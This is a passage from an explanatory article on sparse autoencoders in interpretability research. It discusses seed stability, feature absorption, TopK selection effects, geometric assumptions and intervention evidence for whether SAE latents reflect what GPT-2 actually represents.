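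This explanation probably covers some unstable latents in real networks, but the subspace they share has far more than two dimensions. By the measure Gerasimov and colleagues used, unstable latents occupied about 60 per cent of GPT-2's dimensions, compared with 80 per cent for stable latents. They acknowledge that their results do not show that every unstable latent arises this way.

Stability can distinguish a trained network from a random one. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable latents disappeared, but the SAEs' explanations could still score highly. Stability is therefore a useful addition to interpretability scores.

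Stability across seeds can't show that a latent comes from the network alone, because changing the seed leaves the objective the same. A feature that the sparsity penalty always favours will be stable whether or not the network uses it. In the GPT-2 experiments, stability depended strongly on the choice of penalty. SAEs with a penalty on summed activity had almost no unstable latents, compared with 5 to 12 per cent for TopK, though they reconstructed the activations less well.

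### Changing the size and the sparsity rule

According to Gerasimov and colleagues, Leask and colleagues found in 2025 that features also vary with the size of the dictionary, and argued that latents are not canonical units. A larger dictionary adds features to a smaller one and can also divide the same activations differently.

The number of latents allowed to be active also matters. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, tested whether latents in TopK SAEs stay active when a sentence is paraphrased. For fairly rare latents, the probability of staying active fell from 0.65 to 0.50 as the number of active latents rose from 32 to 128, even as reconstruction improved. Increasing the dictionary size from 3,072 to 12,288 had almost no effect on this probability.

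Huang and colleagues trace the problem to the cut-off between the latents that a TopK SAE keeps and those it sets to zero. When the SAE keeps more latents, more latents have scores close to the cut-off, so a slight change in the activation can alter which ones are kept. When the text was paraphrased, latents nearest the cut-off dropped out 94 per cent of the time, and those furthest above it less than 1 per cent of the time. Some rare latents may respond to wording, in which case they should change. But the strong dependence on the cut-off suggests that many disappear because of the SAE's selection rule rather than because the network represents the paraphrase differently.

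### When a specific feature absorbs a general one

The sparsity objective can produce gaps like the one mentioned earlier, where a latent for words starting with S misses "short". Suppose one direction, (1, 0), represents "starts with S" and another, (0, 1), represents the word "short". Every time "short" appears, both features are present, so the activation is (1, 1). Other words starting with S give (1, 0). These two dictionaries both reconstruct the activations exactly:

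| Dictionary | Latents active for "short" | Sum of activations |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) | 1 | 1.41 |

Sparsity favours the second dictionary because its latent for "short" also encodes that the word starts with S, so the general latent for words starting with S does not activate on "short".

Chanin and colleagues studied this effect, called feature absorption, in 2025. In the example, absorption follows entirely from the objective and the fact that one feature always implies the other. More data or a better optimiser would not remove the gap, because the dictionary with the gap scores better on the objective. Retraining with a different seed would not reveal the gap.

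### The geometry that a design assumes

Each SAE design also makes assumptions about how a network arranges its concepts, as Hindupur and colleagues discussed in 2025. Suppose the activation (1, 0) means "warm" and (3, 0) means "hot". A JumpReLU latent with a threshold of 2 can respond to "hot" alone. A TopK SAE without bias terms cannot have such a latent, because tripling an activation triples every latent's match to it, so the ranking doesn't change and the same latents are active for both. This is an advantage if the length of the activation only indicates how strongly a feature is present, but a limitation if different lengths represent different concepts.

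A concept may also need more than one direction. For example, the orientation of a curve is circular, and a network could represent it as a ring. An SAE could describe the ring with a few latents that together span its plane, or with many that each cover a short arc. Bhalla and colleagues (2026) report that SAEs can capture curved structures either way. If several descriptions are equally valid, we should expect SAEs trained with different seeds to learn different latents.

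SAE training also ignores the order of the text. The loss is an average over separate tokens, so shuffling them would not change it. In the probabilistic reading of sparse coding, this treats successive tokens as independent, even though topic and tone usually last for many tokens. Slow feature analysis relies on this persistence. The standard SAE objective does not favor latents that stay active across tokens, so an SAE might use a series of brief latents to describe something the network represents as one lasting property.

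### Evidence from interventions

The best evidence that SAE features come from the network is from interventions in which editing a latent has the predicted effect on the model and editing a random direction does not.

One test uses sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 should complete with "Mary". Researchers had already worked out much of how GPT-2 does this, so they knew which information an edit should affect. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes a 2025 study by Makelov and colleagues that tried to control the model's answers by editing a few latents. SAEs with a frozen random decoder did markedly worse than fully trained ones. This is good evidence that training finds directions the network uses, at least for this task. Probing scores do not separate trained SAEs from random ones this clearly.

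Editing a fact about a city is a weaker test of individual latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of editing task as Korznikov and colleagues to find the latents needed to change a city's country. Across 5,000 examples, their procedure selected 2,828 latents in a TopK SAE and 12,900 in a ReLU SAE. Only some of these are active for any one city, but an edit that uses so many latents can work without each one corresponding to a concept. This may be why SAEs with partly random weights can do well at this editing task.

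Hoang and colleagues also tested what individual latents do by removing each one in many contexts and measuring how the scores for the next token changed. Their baseline was the SAE's full reconstruction instead of the original activation, so the reconstruction error didn't count as an effect of the latent. Few latents changed the output in one consistent direction. Latents involved in recalling facts often had effects that varied in only a few directions, while those involved in copying or following a rule in the prompt mostly had scattered effects.

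Scattered effects alone can't show whether a latent is an artefact. A latent that helps the network copy a word should affect different outputs for different words. But a latent that the SAE had put together from several unrelated functions would also have scattered effects.

Researchers dispute the evidence on steering, which means strengthening a latent to push the model towards some behaviour. Hoang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues in which simpler methods often outperformed SAE latents. They also cite Arad and colleagues, who found that some latents mainly detect patterns in the input while others have an understandable effect on the output, so the choice of latent matters. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) replies that SAEs can outperform the simple methods. Better steering would make SAEs more useful, but a direction can steer a model well even if the model doesn't normally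 use it.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish showing that a component affects behaviour from showing what it does. When researchers remove a component, later parts of the network can partly compensate, so the measured effect also depends on how the rest of the network responds. Hu and colleagues recommend interventions for which rival explanations predict different results.

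Absorption would be a good case for such a test. The SAE's general latent for words starting with S does not activate on "short", so removing it there changes nothing. A researcher could instead subtract the direction (1, 0) from the activation. If the network represents the first letter separately, this should impair its answers about how "short" is spelled but leave its use of the word's meaning largely intact. If the network represents "short" as a single feature, as the SAE's dictionary implies, subtracting the direction should impair both.
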